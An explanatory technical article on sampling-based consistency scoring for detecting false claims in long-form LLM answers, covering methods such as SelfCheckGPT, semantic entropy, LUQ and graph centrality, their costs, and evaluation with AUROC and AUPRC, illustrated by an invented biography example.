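# Sampling-based consistency as a predictor of factual errors in long-form LLM output, and how it is tested

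## Background: repeated answers, claims and the question being tested

Large language models (LLMs) often mix true statements with false ones in the text they write. Sampling-based consistency is a way of guessing which statements are true without looking anything up. A user asks the model the same question several times, and each statement in one of the answers gets a higher score the more of the other answers agree with it. Researchers have developed the method mainly for long-form output, meaning answers of several sentences or more that contain many separate factual statements. Experiments are needed to show whether the scores separate true statements from false ones.

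### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The pieces that a model writes are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, set out the arithmetic. At each step the model computes a raw score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever text it has already produced. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

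*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is like cutting a line of length 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as its token is probable. A pseudo-random number picks a point on the line, and the program adds the token whose segment contains that point to the text. It then starts again.

The *T* in the formula is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

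| Candidate | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Token 2 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Token 3 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Token 4 | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

Temperature changes the odds of drawing each token but never the tokens' order. The odds of drawing token 1 rather than token 2 are exp(1.15/*T*) to 1, or about 10 to 1 at temperature 0.5, 3.2 to 1 at temperature 1 and 1.8 to 1 at temperature 2. In this sense, temperature "does not change what the model knows" (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), only how often the draw gives something other than the top token. As *T* approaches zero, the draw always gives the top token, which is known as greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing, keeping either the *k* most probable tokens (top-k)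 or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p).

Temperature affects how much the sampled answers can disagree. At temperature zero, they would all be nearly identical, so every statement would have full agreement whether or not it was true. Researchers therefore usually draw the comparison answers at a higher temperature. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generated the answer to be checked at temperature 0 and 20 comparison answers at temperature 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used 0.1 and 1 respectively, and report that their method was not particularly sensitive to the details of the sampling.

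A single different token can change the rest of an answer, because the model generates each later token from a context that includes it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. Two long answers sampled at temperature 1 will therefore hardly ever match word for word.

In practice, repeated answers may differ even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the engineer Horace He, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, all at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. They differed because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding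 then makes the sums differ slightly, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect as a continuing problem for anyone who treats greedy decoding as reproducible.

All 1,000 Feynman texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words about where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is a borough of New York City. Answers can differ in wording but agree on the facts, so a useful comparison has to be based on content. Answers can also differ in what they cover. When Farquhar and colleagues had a model regenerate sentences of a biography, it would write about family one time and profession the next.

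### Claims, and what counts as an error

A factual error in a long answer is a false claim. A claim is a short statement extracted from the answer that someone can check on its own. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) calls this unit an atomic fact and defines it as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer", which contains five claims. Any one of them could be wrong while the others are right. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 atomic facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A whole biography contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, depending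 on the system that wrote it.

A long answer contains many claims, so a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" omits most of what a reader would want to know. Suppose an answer has 25 claims and each is true with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance that all 25 are true is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. A strict verdict, which requires every claim to be true, would then mark 72% of answers incorrect even though they come from a source whose claims are true 95% of the time. It would also treat an answer with one wrong date the same as a complete fabrication. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth, which would both score zero under a strict rule.

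Measured accuracy depends on the unit of judgement. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues collected from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. The unit can also change which model looks better. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reports error rates per claim and per answer for ChatGPT with web browsing switched on. A marginally smaller share of o3's claims were wrong than of GPT-4o's (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of its answers contained at least one major wrong claim (22.0% against 20.6%). This may be partly because o3's answers contained more claims, which gave them more chances to include an error. They averaged 7.7 correct claims, against 6.8 for GPT-4o.

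Reporting a percentage for each answer is fairer than giving a single verdict, but it doesn't show readers which statements to distrust. Errors are also spread unevenly. Min and colleagues found that statements late in a biography were markedly less accurate than those near the start. They suggest this happens because models state the most common information first and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Researchers are therefore interested in scoring every claim.

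### The idea

If a model learned a fact in training, the tokens that express it should be probable, and repeated answers should consistently include it. If the model has no relevant information, its probabilities should spread over many plausible continuations, and repeated answers should differ. In an example from Manakul and colleagues, "footballer" is far more probable than "carpenter" after "Lionel Messi is a", but after "John Smith is a" the model has no good basis for favoring one profession over another. In a more realistic medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D, even though the instructions were identical.

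Each "should" in that paragraph marks a conjecture. Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They note that a model can also be wrong in the same way every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Comparing the model's answers with one another cannot detect such an error.

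Consistency scoring is a black-box method that uses only the text a model produces, so anyone who can send a prompt can use it. Three other signals are easy to confuse with it. Token probability measures how likely the model was to choose the particular words it wrote. It requires numbers a provider may not release, and it can be low for a well-known fact that can be phrased in many ways. Stated confidence is the figure a model writes when a user asks how sure it is of a claim. Checking against a source compares the claim with an outside document, so it is only possible where a suitable document exists.

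### The test in five steps

To find out whether the conjecture holds, researchers need claims whose truth they can establish by some other route. The test in its current form, which Bouchard and colleagues follow, runs like this:

1. Generate the answers. The model receives a prompt and writes the original response, the answer under examination. It then writes *m* further answers to the same prompt, drawn with randomness: the sampled responses.
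2. Extract the claims. An LLM, which need not be the one that wrote the answer, breaks the original response into claims.
3. Score the claims. Each claim receives a consistency score, a number that rises with the agreement of the sampled responses. (There are several formulas; the simplest averages how strongly each sampled response supports the claim.)
4. Label the claims. A grader, either a person or another model, compares each claim with a reference source such as a Wikipedia article and marks it true or false.
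5. Compare scores with labels. If the idea is right, true claims should tend to have higher scores than false ones, and a statistic such as AUROC measures how reliably they do.

Bouchard and colleagues ran these steps on five models with two sets of prompts: 500 requests for biographies, and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves of the human body and mountains. They drew 10 sampled responses per prompt, and an original response contained about 25 claims, so scoring one answer took about 250 comparisons between a claim and a sampled response. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted and graded the claims. The researchers removed subjective judgements before the comparison because they can't be checked against a source.

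The design depends on keeping steps 3 and 4 separate. The score comes from the model's own text, and the label comes from the reference source. If the reference influenced the score, the score could match the label well even if consistency did not predict errors.

Outside the test, only the first three steps take place. A reader deciding which parts of an answer to trust has the scores but no labels, and must use earlier tests to judge how far to rely on a high score. Those tests usually cover subjects that are well documented on Wikipedia. For example, the mountains, elements and other topics in the second set of prompts were those with the longest Wikipedia articles in their categories. The results may not carry over to poorly documented subjects.

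### An invented example

A small example will serve for the calculations in later sections. Everything in it is invented, including the person. A model receives a request for a short biography of Edda Tornquist and writes this original response:

> Edda Tornquist was a botanist from Bergen who specialised in mosses. She studied at the University of Oslo, published her first book in 1952 and received a royal medal in 1970. She also played the cello in an amateur quartet.

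The model then writes five sampled responses (*m* = 5). The original response contains seven claims. A grader using a reliable biography finds four of them true and three false. Each claim's count is the number of sampled responses that support it.

| Claim | Label | Sampled responses that support it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Tornquist was a botanist. | True | 5 |
| B. Tornquist came from Bergen. | True | 4 |
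| C. Tornquist specialised in mosses. | True | 4 |
| D. Tornquist played the cello in an amateur quartet. | True | 1 |
| E. Tornquist studied at the University of Oslo. | False | 4 |
| F. Tornquist published her first book in 1952. | False | 1 |
| G. Tornquist received a royal medal in 1970. | False | 0 |

Five of the claims fit the idea's prediction. The botanist, Bergen and the mosses recur in the other answers, but those answers give different dates for the book and none mentions a medal.

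Claims D and E do not fit this pattern. The cello claim is true, but it is a detail that a short biography can leave out, and four of the five sampled responses omit it without contradicting it. The Oslo claim is false, since Tornquist studied in Copenhagen, but four of the five sampled responses include it. It is a repeated error, a false claim that the model makes in most of its answers, and it is easy to believe about a Norwegian scientist. A reader who removed every claim with fewer than three supporting responses would be right to remove the book date and the medal, but would also remove the true cello claim and keep the false Oslo claim.

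## How a claim gets its consistency score

The Tornquist table listed how many sampled responses support each claim. Counting them automatically requires a rule for deciding whether a response supports a claim. The rules in use differ most in how they treat responses that don't address the claim at all.

Bouchard and colleagues sort these rules into four families, each of which scores a unit, either a sentence or a claim. The first compares the unit with each whole sampled response, and the second compares it with the most similar unit in each response. The third turns the unit into a question and compares the answers. The fourth puts claims and responses into a graph and measures how central each claim is. A program can then combine the unit scores into one score for the whole answer, usually by taking their mean.

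### Comparing a claim with each whole response

The simplest family averages one number per sampled response. For a claim *s* and sampled responses *y*₁ to *y*ₘ:

score(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ η(*y*ⱼ, *s*)

Here η (eta) is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how well a response agrees with the claim. It usually comes from a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that reads two texts and gives probabilities for three verdicts: the first text entails the second (*e*), contradicts it (*c*), or does neither (*n*, for neutral). The three probabilities add up to 1. Bouchard and colleagues compare three ways of turning them into η:

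- entailment probability, η = *e*
- non-contradiction, η = 1 − *c*
- contrasted entailment, η = *e* / (*e* + *c*), which ignores the neutral verdict

Averaging the first of these over the sampled responses gives claim-response entailment.

All three methods give similar scores when a response plainly states or denies the claim, but very different scores when it doesn't mention the claim. For example, one sampled response mentions the true cello claim and four omit it. If the NLI model returns *e* = 0.95, *n* = 0.04 and *c* = 0.01 for the response that mentions it, and *e* = 0.02, *n* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.03 for each of the others, claim-response entailment is (0.95 + 4 × 0.02) / 5 = 0.21. Non-contradiction is (0.99 + 4 × 0.97) / 5 = 0.97. Contrasted entailment is 0.95/0.96 = 0.99 for the first response and 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 for each of the others, an average of 0.52.

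The table adds two of the false claims under the same assumptions. Each response that gives a different date for the book has *e* = 0.01, *n* = 0.04 and *c* = 0.95.

| Claim | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello (true; one response agrees, four are silent) | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Book in 1952 (false; one agrees, four contradict) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
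| Medal in 1970 (false; all five are silent) | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Entailment scores a response that doesn't mention a claim almost as low as one that contradicts it. The invented medal therefore gets a low score, but the cello claim scores about the same as the wrong date. Non-contradiction counts a silent response as agreement, so it gives the wrong date a low score but not the invented medal. Contrasted entailment ranks the three claims best here, but its value for a silent response is unstable because it depends on the ratio of two small probabilities. If the NLI model had returned 0.03 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction, instead of 0.02 and 0.03, each silent response would have contributed 0.60 instead of 0.40, although the neutral probability was 0.95 both times.

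SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, has five variants, and the NLI variant belongs here. It scores sentences on a reversed scale, where 1 means probable error. It takes the raw scores *z* that the NLI model gives to entailment and contradiction, and computes

P(contradict) = exp(*z*_c) / (exp(*z*_e) + exp(*z*_c))

The average of this fraction over the sampled responses is one minus contrasted entailment. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the entailment probability divided by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities. It drops the neutral class on the grounds that neutral sentences generally don't affect the factuality of a response. It prefers entailment to contradiction because a response can avoid contradicting a sentence simply by being irrelevant to it. That is a good argument for using the plain entailment probability, with the neutral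 class kept. Once the neutral class is dropped, the two remaining probabilities add up to 1, so for a single sentence, choosing entailment over contradiction only reverses the scale.

LUQ differs in what it does next. SelfCheckGPT scores only the original response. LUQ lets every response take a turn as the one under examination, compares its sentences with all the others, and averages the results into a single uncertainty figure for the prompt:

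*U*(*x*) = (1/(*n* + 1)) Σᵢ (1 − *C*(*x*, *r*ᵢ))

In this formula, *n* + 1 is the total number of responses and *C*(*x*, *r*ᵢ) is the average support that response *r*ᵢ gets from the rest. The result shows which prompts a model answers unreliably, and the sentence scores used to compute it help a reader find the error. A variant, LUQ-Atomic, scores claims instead of sentences.

An LLM can replace the NLI model. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant gives an LLM one sampled response and one sentence and asks whether the response supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is again the average. If the response doesn't mention what the sentence claims, the correct answer is "No", so the variant behaves like entailment probability but with discrete values instead of continuous ones. Manakul and colleagues found that weaker models, including an early LLaMA,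 could not do the task.

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of check to smaller units. It represents each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). The FactSelfCheck-Text score is the share of sampled responses that an LLM judges not to support the triple.

Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties. With five sampled responses, a claim can have only six different scores, so several claims in a 25-claim answer must share a score. One remedy is to add the confidence that the model states when asked about each claim. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses this method as a baseline.

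### Matching each sentence with its closest counterpart

A whole biography is a long text to hand to an NLI model. Zhang and colleagues suspected that length was limiting their classifier and designed LUQ-Pair, which compares a sentence with one sentence at a time and keeps the best result from each response:

score(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ max η(*s*′, *s*), where *s*′ runs over the sentences of *y*ⱼ

Checking a claim against one sentence of a sampled response at a time makes each comparison easier, but it can miss support spread over several sentences. For example, neither "Tornquist was a botanist" nor "Tornquist came from Bergen" alone entails "Tornquist was a botanist from Bergen", but a response containing both sentences does.

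The maximum also works badly with some choices of η. Suppose one sentence of a sampled response dates the first book to 1949, and the next describes Tornquist as a specialist in mosses. The first sentence contradicts the 1952 claim. The second is irrelevant to the claim, so its non-contradiction value is close to 1, and this becomes the maximum. Almost any claim will score near 1 by this rule, whatever the sampled responses contain. This would explain why Bouchard and colleagues found that matched non-contradiction did about as well as guessing on their science and geography prompts.

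SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore variant uses the same matching without an NLI model. BERTScore compares the words of two texts using a language model's numerical representations of those words. It recognizes paraphrases, but two sentences that differ only in a year also score as very similar, even though at most one of them can be right. Bouchard and colleagues also try cosine similarity, which compares a single representation of each whole text, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1 as (cos + 1)/2.

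The graph-based version of FactSelfCheck fits here too, with exact identity as the measure of agreement. An LLM extracts triples from the original response and from every sampled response, and the frequency-based score for a fact *f* is

*H*(*f*) = 1 − (share of sampled responses whose triples include *f*)

Exact matching would fail if the LLM wrote "born in" for one response and "came from" for another. Sawczyn and colleagues therefore give the LLM the names and relations it found in the original response and have it use those when it reads the sampled responses. In a second version, an LLM judges whether each response's set of triples supports the fact, which allows for matches in meaning.

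One SelfCheckGPT variant lies outside all four families because it doesn't compare meanings. It counts words in the sampled responses and the original response together and uses the counts to estimate each word's probability, *p̃*. A sentence's score is max(−log *p̃*) over its words, so the rarest word determines it. In the Tornquist responses, "medal" occurs once, in the original response, so the sentence that contains it gets a high error score. An averaged version takes the mean of −log *p̃* over the sentence, and longer word sequences can replace single words.

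### Asking the model about the claim

All the scores so far depend on whether the sampled responses mention the claim. Asking the model a direct question removes that dependence. Four of five short biographies may not mention the cello, but every answer to "Which instrument did Tornquist play?" is relevant to the claim that Tornquist played it.

Farquhar and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind, the long-form version of semantic entropy. Entropy measures how widely a set of outcomes is spread, and semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings, so that two phrasings of one answer count as the same outcome. The procedure begins when an LLM lists the claims in a passage. For each claim an LLM writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer, in two batches of three. Its instructions rule out yes-or-no questions and questions that use specific facts from the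 claim. The original model then answers each question three times, in as few words as possible and with the preceding part of the passage in view. The program adds the original claim to the three new answers, sorts the four items into groups *C*ᵢ that share a meaning, and computes

SE = −Σᵢ P(*C*ᵢ) ln P(*C*ᵢ)

where P(*C*ᵢ) is the share of the items in group *i*. The average over the six questions is the claim's score, and a high value indicates probable error. This is the discrete form of the measure. The full form replaces the shares with sums of the model's own probabilities for the answers in each group, which GPT-4 did not expose at the time.

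Suppose the question is when Tornquist published her first book, and the three answers are 1949, 1952 and 1955. Adding the claim's own date, 1952, makes four items in three groups. The 1952 group holds 1/2 of the items and the other two hold 1/4 each, so the entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 2 × 0.25 ln 4 = 1.04. If all four items matched, the entropy would be 0, and if all four differed, it would be ln 4 = 1.39.

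The grouping rule affects the result. In their tests on short questions, Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each entailed the other. This separated "in 1998" from "on 1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, which made a correct answer look doubtful. For biographies, they required only that one answer entail the other and that neither contradict the other, so the two dates would fall into one group. The program also assigns the maximum entropy when more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

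Entropy measures how much the answers vary, which is different from how much they support the claim. If all three new answers are 1949 and the claim is 1952, the groups hold 3/4 and 1/4 of the items and the entropy is 0.56. It is also 0.56 if two of the new answers match the claim and one differs. No new answer backs the claim in the first case, and most do in the second. The general formula of Bouchard and colleagues goes further in this direction:

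score(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ η(*a*₀, *a*ⱼ)

Here *a*₀ to *a*ₘ are all fresh answers to the question about *s*, so the claim doesn't affect the score once the question has been written. If every answer is 1949, the claim that the book appeared in 1952 still gets a perfect score.

Questions can also have several correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that writing well-targeted questions is the main source of error in their procedure, and Bouchard and colleagues show why one-fact claims make this harder. Their example is "Katherine Ryan was an actor", one of five claims from the sentence about Ryan's professions. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has at least five correct answers. If the model replies "comedian", "comedian" and "writer", the program combines these with "actor" and gets an entropy of 1.04, the same as for Tornquist's doubtful book date, even though all four answers are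 true. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question contains the fact it should test.

The full sentence avoids this problem because "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has a single correct answer, the complete list. Bouchard and colleagues see this as one reason why question-based scores usually did better on sentences than on claims in their experiments. They also note that the claims of Farquhar and colleagues were coarser and often contained several facts, which would have made good questions easier to write. The problem affects claims about anything a person or thing can have more than one of, such as books, awards or children.

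SelfCheckGPT's question-answering variant uses questions to compare the original response with ordinary sampled responses. One model writes multiple-choice questions about a sentence, and another answers them from the original response and then from each sampled response. The score for a question is the share of sampled responses that lead to a different answer. Because the original model isn't given these questions, a sampled response may again lack the relevant information. For example, a reader can't tell which instrument Tornquist played from a biography that doesn't mention music. Manakul and colleagues therefore adjust the counts using an estimate of whether each text contains enough information to answer the question.

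### Linking claims and responses in a graph

Jiang and colleagues start from the same yes-or-no verdicts but also consider which claims occur together. They extract claims from several responses, including the original one, and an LLM merges the lists one at a time, adding a claim only if the merged list doesn't already cover it. Each claim and each response becomes a point (a node) in a graph. A line joins a claim to a response if the LLM judges that the response supports the claim. No line joins two claims or two responses.

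The number of lines that end at a claim is its degree. Divided by the number of responses, the degree is simply the share of responses that support the claim, so the basic consistency score is already a graph measure. Closeness uses the rest of the graph as well. The distance *d*(*v*, *u*) between two nodes is the smallest number of lines on a path from one to the other, and in a graph where a path joins every pair of nodes, the closeness of *v* is

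closeness(*v*) = (|*V*| − 1) / Σᵤ *d*(*v*, *u*)

where |*V*| is the number of nodes. A small graph for Tornquist can hold the original response, three of the sampled responses, three claims from the original response and one claim that appears only in sampled responses, that Tornquist taught in Bergen. It has eight nodes.

| Claim | Original | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Degree | Sum of distances | Closeness |
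|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 10 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Cello | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 | 14 | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| Book in 1952 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 | 16 | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| Taught in Bergen | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 16 | 7/16 = 0.44 |

The cello and book date claims each have two supporting responses, so they have the same degree. Both are one line away from those two responses, three lines from the other two, and two lines from each of the other claims in the original response. They differ only in their distance from the teaching claim. The cello claim is two lines from it because Sample 1 contains both. The book date claim is four lines from it because no response contains both. Closeness therefore ranks the cello claim higher.

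This order is correct only because of where the example places the teaching claim. If samples 2 and 3 had mentioned the teaching and sample 1 had not, the false book date would have come out ahead. The case for closeness is therefore statistical. In biographies by GPT-3.5, Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tended to lie farther from other claims than true ones did, meaning they shared fewer responses with the claims that most responses contain. Closeness may also favor claims that appear in a long response, since they are two lines away from many others.

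Without the extra claims, the graph would hold only claims from the original response, and closeness would rank them in the same order as degree, provided each sampled response supported at least one of them. Every pair of claims would be exactly two lines apart, because the original response supports them all. Each claim would be one line from the sampled responses that support it and three lines from the rest.

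Bouchard and colleagues rescale closeness so that a claim in every response scores 1, which leaves the order within an answer unchanged. Researchers have tried five other measures on these graphs:

| Measure | Formula for claim *v* | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | Σ σₐᵦ(*v*) / σₐᵦ | Share of the shortest paths between other nodes *a* and *b* that pass through *v* |
| Eigenvector | *x*(*v*) = (1/λ) Σ *x*(*u*) over neighbors *u* | Whether the neighbors of *v* are central themselves (λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's table of links) |
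| PageRank | *x*(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/\|*V*\| + *d* Σ *x*(*u*)/*N*(*u*) over neighbors *u* | How often a random walk along the lines visits *v* (*N*(*u*) is the number of neighbors of *u*; *d* is typically 0.85) |
| Harmonic | Σ 1/*d*(*v*, *u*), divided by its maximum | Nearness to other nodes, with less influence from distant ones |
| Laplacian | (*E*(*G*) − *E*(*G* without *v*)) / *E*(*G*) | Fall in *E*, the sum of squared eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, when *v* is removed |

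The first three measures come from Jiang and colleagues. Bouchard and colleagues added the last two and left out the eigenvector measure. PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole graph, so they shrink as the graph grows and are hard to compare between answers.

### What each score costs

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for the work each family requires. There are two kinds of work: comparisons between texts, which a small NLI model can make, and extra generations, each a request to an LLM. The figures below are for 10 sampled responses and an original response with 25 claims in 5 sentences. As in their experiments, the merged list of claims for the graph is about three times as long as the original list, and there is one question per claim or two per sentence, with six answers to each question.

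| Score | Comparisons | Extra generations |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole responses | 10 × 25 = 250 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Graph | 10 × 75 = 750 | 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 |
| Questions about claims | 5 × 25 = 125 | 7 × 25 + 1 = 176 |
| Sentence against whole responses | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 |
| Matched sentences | 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 | 10 |
| Questions about sentences | 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 | 13 × 5 = 65 |

The 11 generations in the first row are the ten sampled responses and one request to extract the claims. The graph needs a further extraction and a merging step for each sampled response. For questions about claims, the 7 is one request to write the question and six to answer it. These answers can be much shorter than a biography, so 176 generations take less compute than 176 biographies would. Matching claims with claims would take 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons per answer, and Bouchard and colleagues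 left that score out of their experiments because of the compute required.

Farquhar and colleagues' settings require even more generations. Each claim takes two requests for questions and 18 answers, so 25 claims take about 500 generations.

The table's figures also apply only if an NLI model makes the comparisons. If an LLM makes them one at a time, as in SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant and FactSelfCheck-Text, the 250 comparisons in the first row require 250 more requests, each with a full sampled response in the prompt. The graph of Jiang and colleagues would require 750 more. FactSelfCheck's frequency-based score avoids most of these requests. For 5 sentences and 10 sampled responses, it takes 17 extraction requests, and a program can then look up the matching triples without a model.

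### Sentences or claims

Scoring sentences takes less computation than scoring claims, because ordinary software can split a text into sentences and an answer has about a fifth as many sentences as claims. Sentences also keep more of their context, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some statements can't be separated from their surroundings.

A sampled response entails a sentence only if it supports every part of the sentence. The second sentence of the Tornquist biography mentions Oslo, the book and the medal. No sampled response mentions the medal, so the sentence's support is 0 out of 5. Scored separately, the claims about Oslo, the book and the medal have 4, 1 and 0 supporting responses. A reader can tell from the sentence's low score that some part of it lacks support, but not which part.

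Sawczyn and colleagues turn claim scores into sentence scores by taking either the mean or the maximum of the error scores in a sentence. For the Oslo sentence, the error scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so the mean is 0.67 and the maximum is 1.0. The maximum reflects the rule that one false fact makes a sentence false, and it worked better on both of their datasets. Converting sentence scores into claim scores loses information, because every claim in a sentence gets the same score.

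Sawczyn and colleagues also tested whether flagging facts instead of sentences helps with correction. They had GPT-4o revise biographies by GPT-3 with no hints, with a list of suspect sentences from SelfCheckGPT, or with a list of suspect facts from FactSelfCheck. GPT-4o judged that Wikipedia supported 23%, 25% and 31% of the resulting sentences, respectively. The list of facts gave the best result, but the two lists differed in method as well as unit, and the researchers had chosen both cut-off scores on the same biographies.

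Splitting an answer into claims can also complicate comparisons between methods. Zhang and colleagues found that LUQ-Atomic tracked the accuracy of biographies better than LUQ for all six models they tested. However, ChatGPT split the text into facts for both LUQ-Atomic and the grading, and they warn that this may have given LUQ-Atomic an unfair advantage over methods that work with whole sentences.

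## Measuring whether true claims rank above false ones

AUROC measures how well a method's scores separate true claims from false ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most common measure in this kind of research. It uses only the order of the scores, so researchers can compare methods whose scores cover different ranges.

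### AUROC

Take one true claim and one false claim at random. AUROC is the chance that the true claim has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. For *n*₁ true claims and *n*₀ false ones,

AUROC = (pairs in which the true claim scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (*n*₁ × *n*₀)

The Tornquist biography has four true claims and three false ones, which make 12 pairs of one true and one false claim. The table shows the result for each pair, with the number of supporting responses in brackets.

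| True claim | Against Oslo (4) | Against book in 1952 (1) | Against medal (0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bergen (4) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Mosses (4) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Cello (1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The total is 9.5 out of 12, or 0.79. A perfect ranking would give 1, a perfectly reversed ranking 0, and random scores 0.5 on average. Every lost point here involves the false Oslo claim or the true cello claim.

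The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A reader accepts every claim whose score meets a threshold, and the curve shows how the shares of true and false claims accepted change as the reader lowers that threshold. At a threshold of four supporting responses, the reader accepts three of the four true claims and one of the three false ones, which gives a point at 0.75 on the vertical axis and 0.33 on the horizontal axis. Joining the points for all thresholds gives the curve, and the area under it is again 0.79.

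Three of the 12 pairs are ties. A finer score would break them, and AUROC could then be anywhere from 8/12 (0.67) to 11/12 (0.92), depending on which claim in each pair ranked higher. Yes-or-no verdicts on *m* sampled responses allow only *m* + 1 possible scores, so ties are most common when *m* is small. If each sampled response supports any true claim with probability 0.8 and any false claim with probability 0.3, then with one sampled response, 38% of pairs tie and AUROC is 0.75. With five, 6% tie and AUROC is 0.95. In practice, extra samples raise AUROC much less, because some true claims rarely recur and some false ones nearly always do. Using an NLI model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also breaks most ties, but the resulting ranking may depend more on how the responses are worded than on whether they agree.

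### What AUROC leaves out

Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC therefore doesn't show where to set the threshold or whether the scores are calibrated, so that a claim scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being true.

AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, the share of claims that are false. Suppose the Tornquist biography had ten false claims in place of each one it has now, all with the same score as the original. Every pair of a true and a false claim would then occur ten times, so AUROC would still be 0.79. But a reader who accepted claims with at least four supporting responses would accept three true claims and ten false ones, instead of three true and one false.

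AUROC gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight, although some errors do more harm than others. For example, two methods might score the same ten true claims and ten false ones. The first ranks one false claim above all the others, the second ranks one true claim below all the others, and both get the rest of the order right. Each orders 90 of the 100 true-false pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. A reader who relies on the five highest-scoring claims would accept a false one with the first method and none with the second. The first method is clearly worse for someone checking drug doses, but the second would cause an editor who deletes low-scoring claims to remove a true one.

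### AUPRC and the choice of the positive class

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on the base rate. It also gives more weight to one end of the ranking. The researcher first chooses which class of claims to detect, known as the positive class. If that class is the true claims, precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of all true claims that the reader accepts. A common formula for the area is

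AUPRC = Σₖ (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) *P*ₖ

where *P*ₖ and *R*ₖ are the precision and recall at the *k*-th threshold, counting down from the highest score, and *R*₀ is 0. For the Tornquist claims:

| Supporting responses needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 4/4 |

AUPRC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.79, which equals the AUROC only by coincidence. If false claims are the positive class, the ranking starts from the lowest score and AUPRC is 0.72. AUROC stays the same, because reversing both the labels and the scores doesn't change the result of any pair. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) treats incorrect responses as the positive class and defines AUROC as the chance that an incorrect response has higher uncertainty than a correct one. A score's AUROC under that definition can be compared directly with one from a study that treats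 correct responses as positive.

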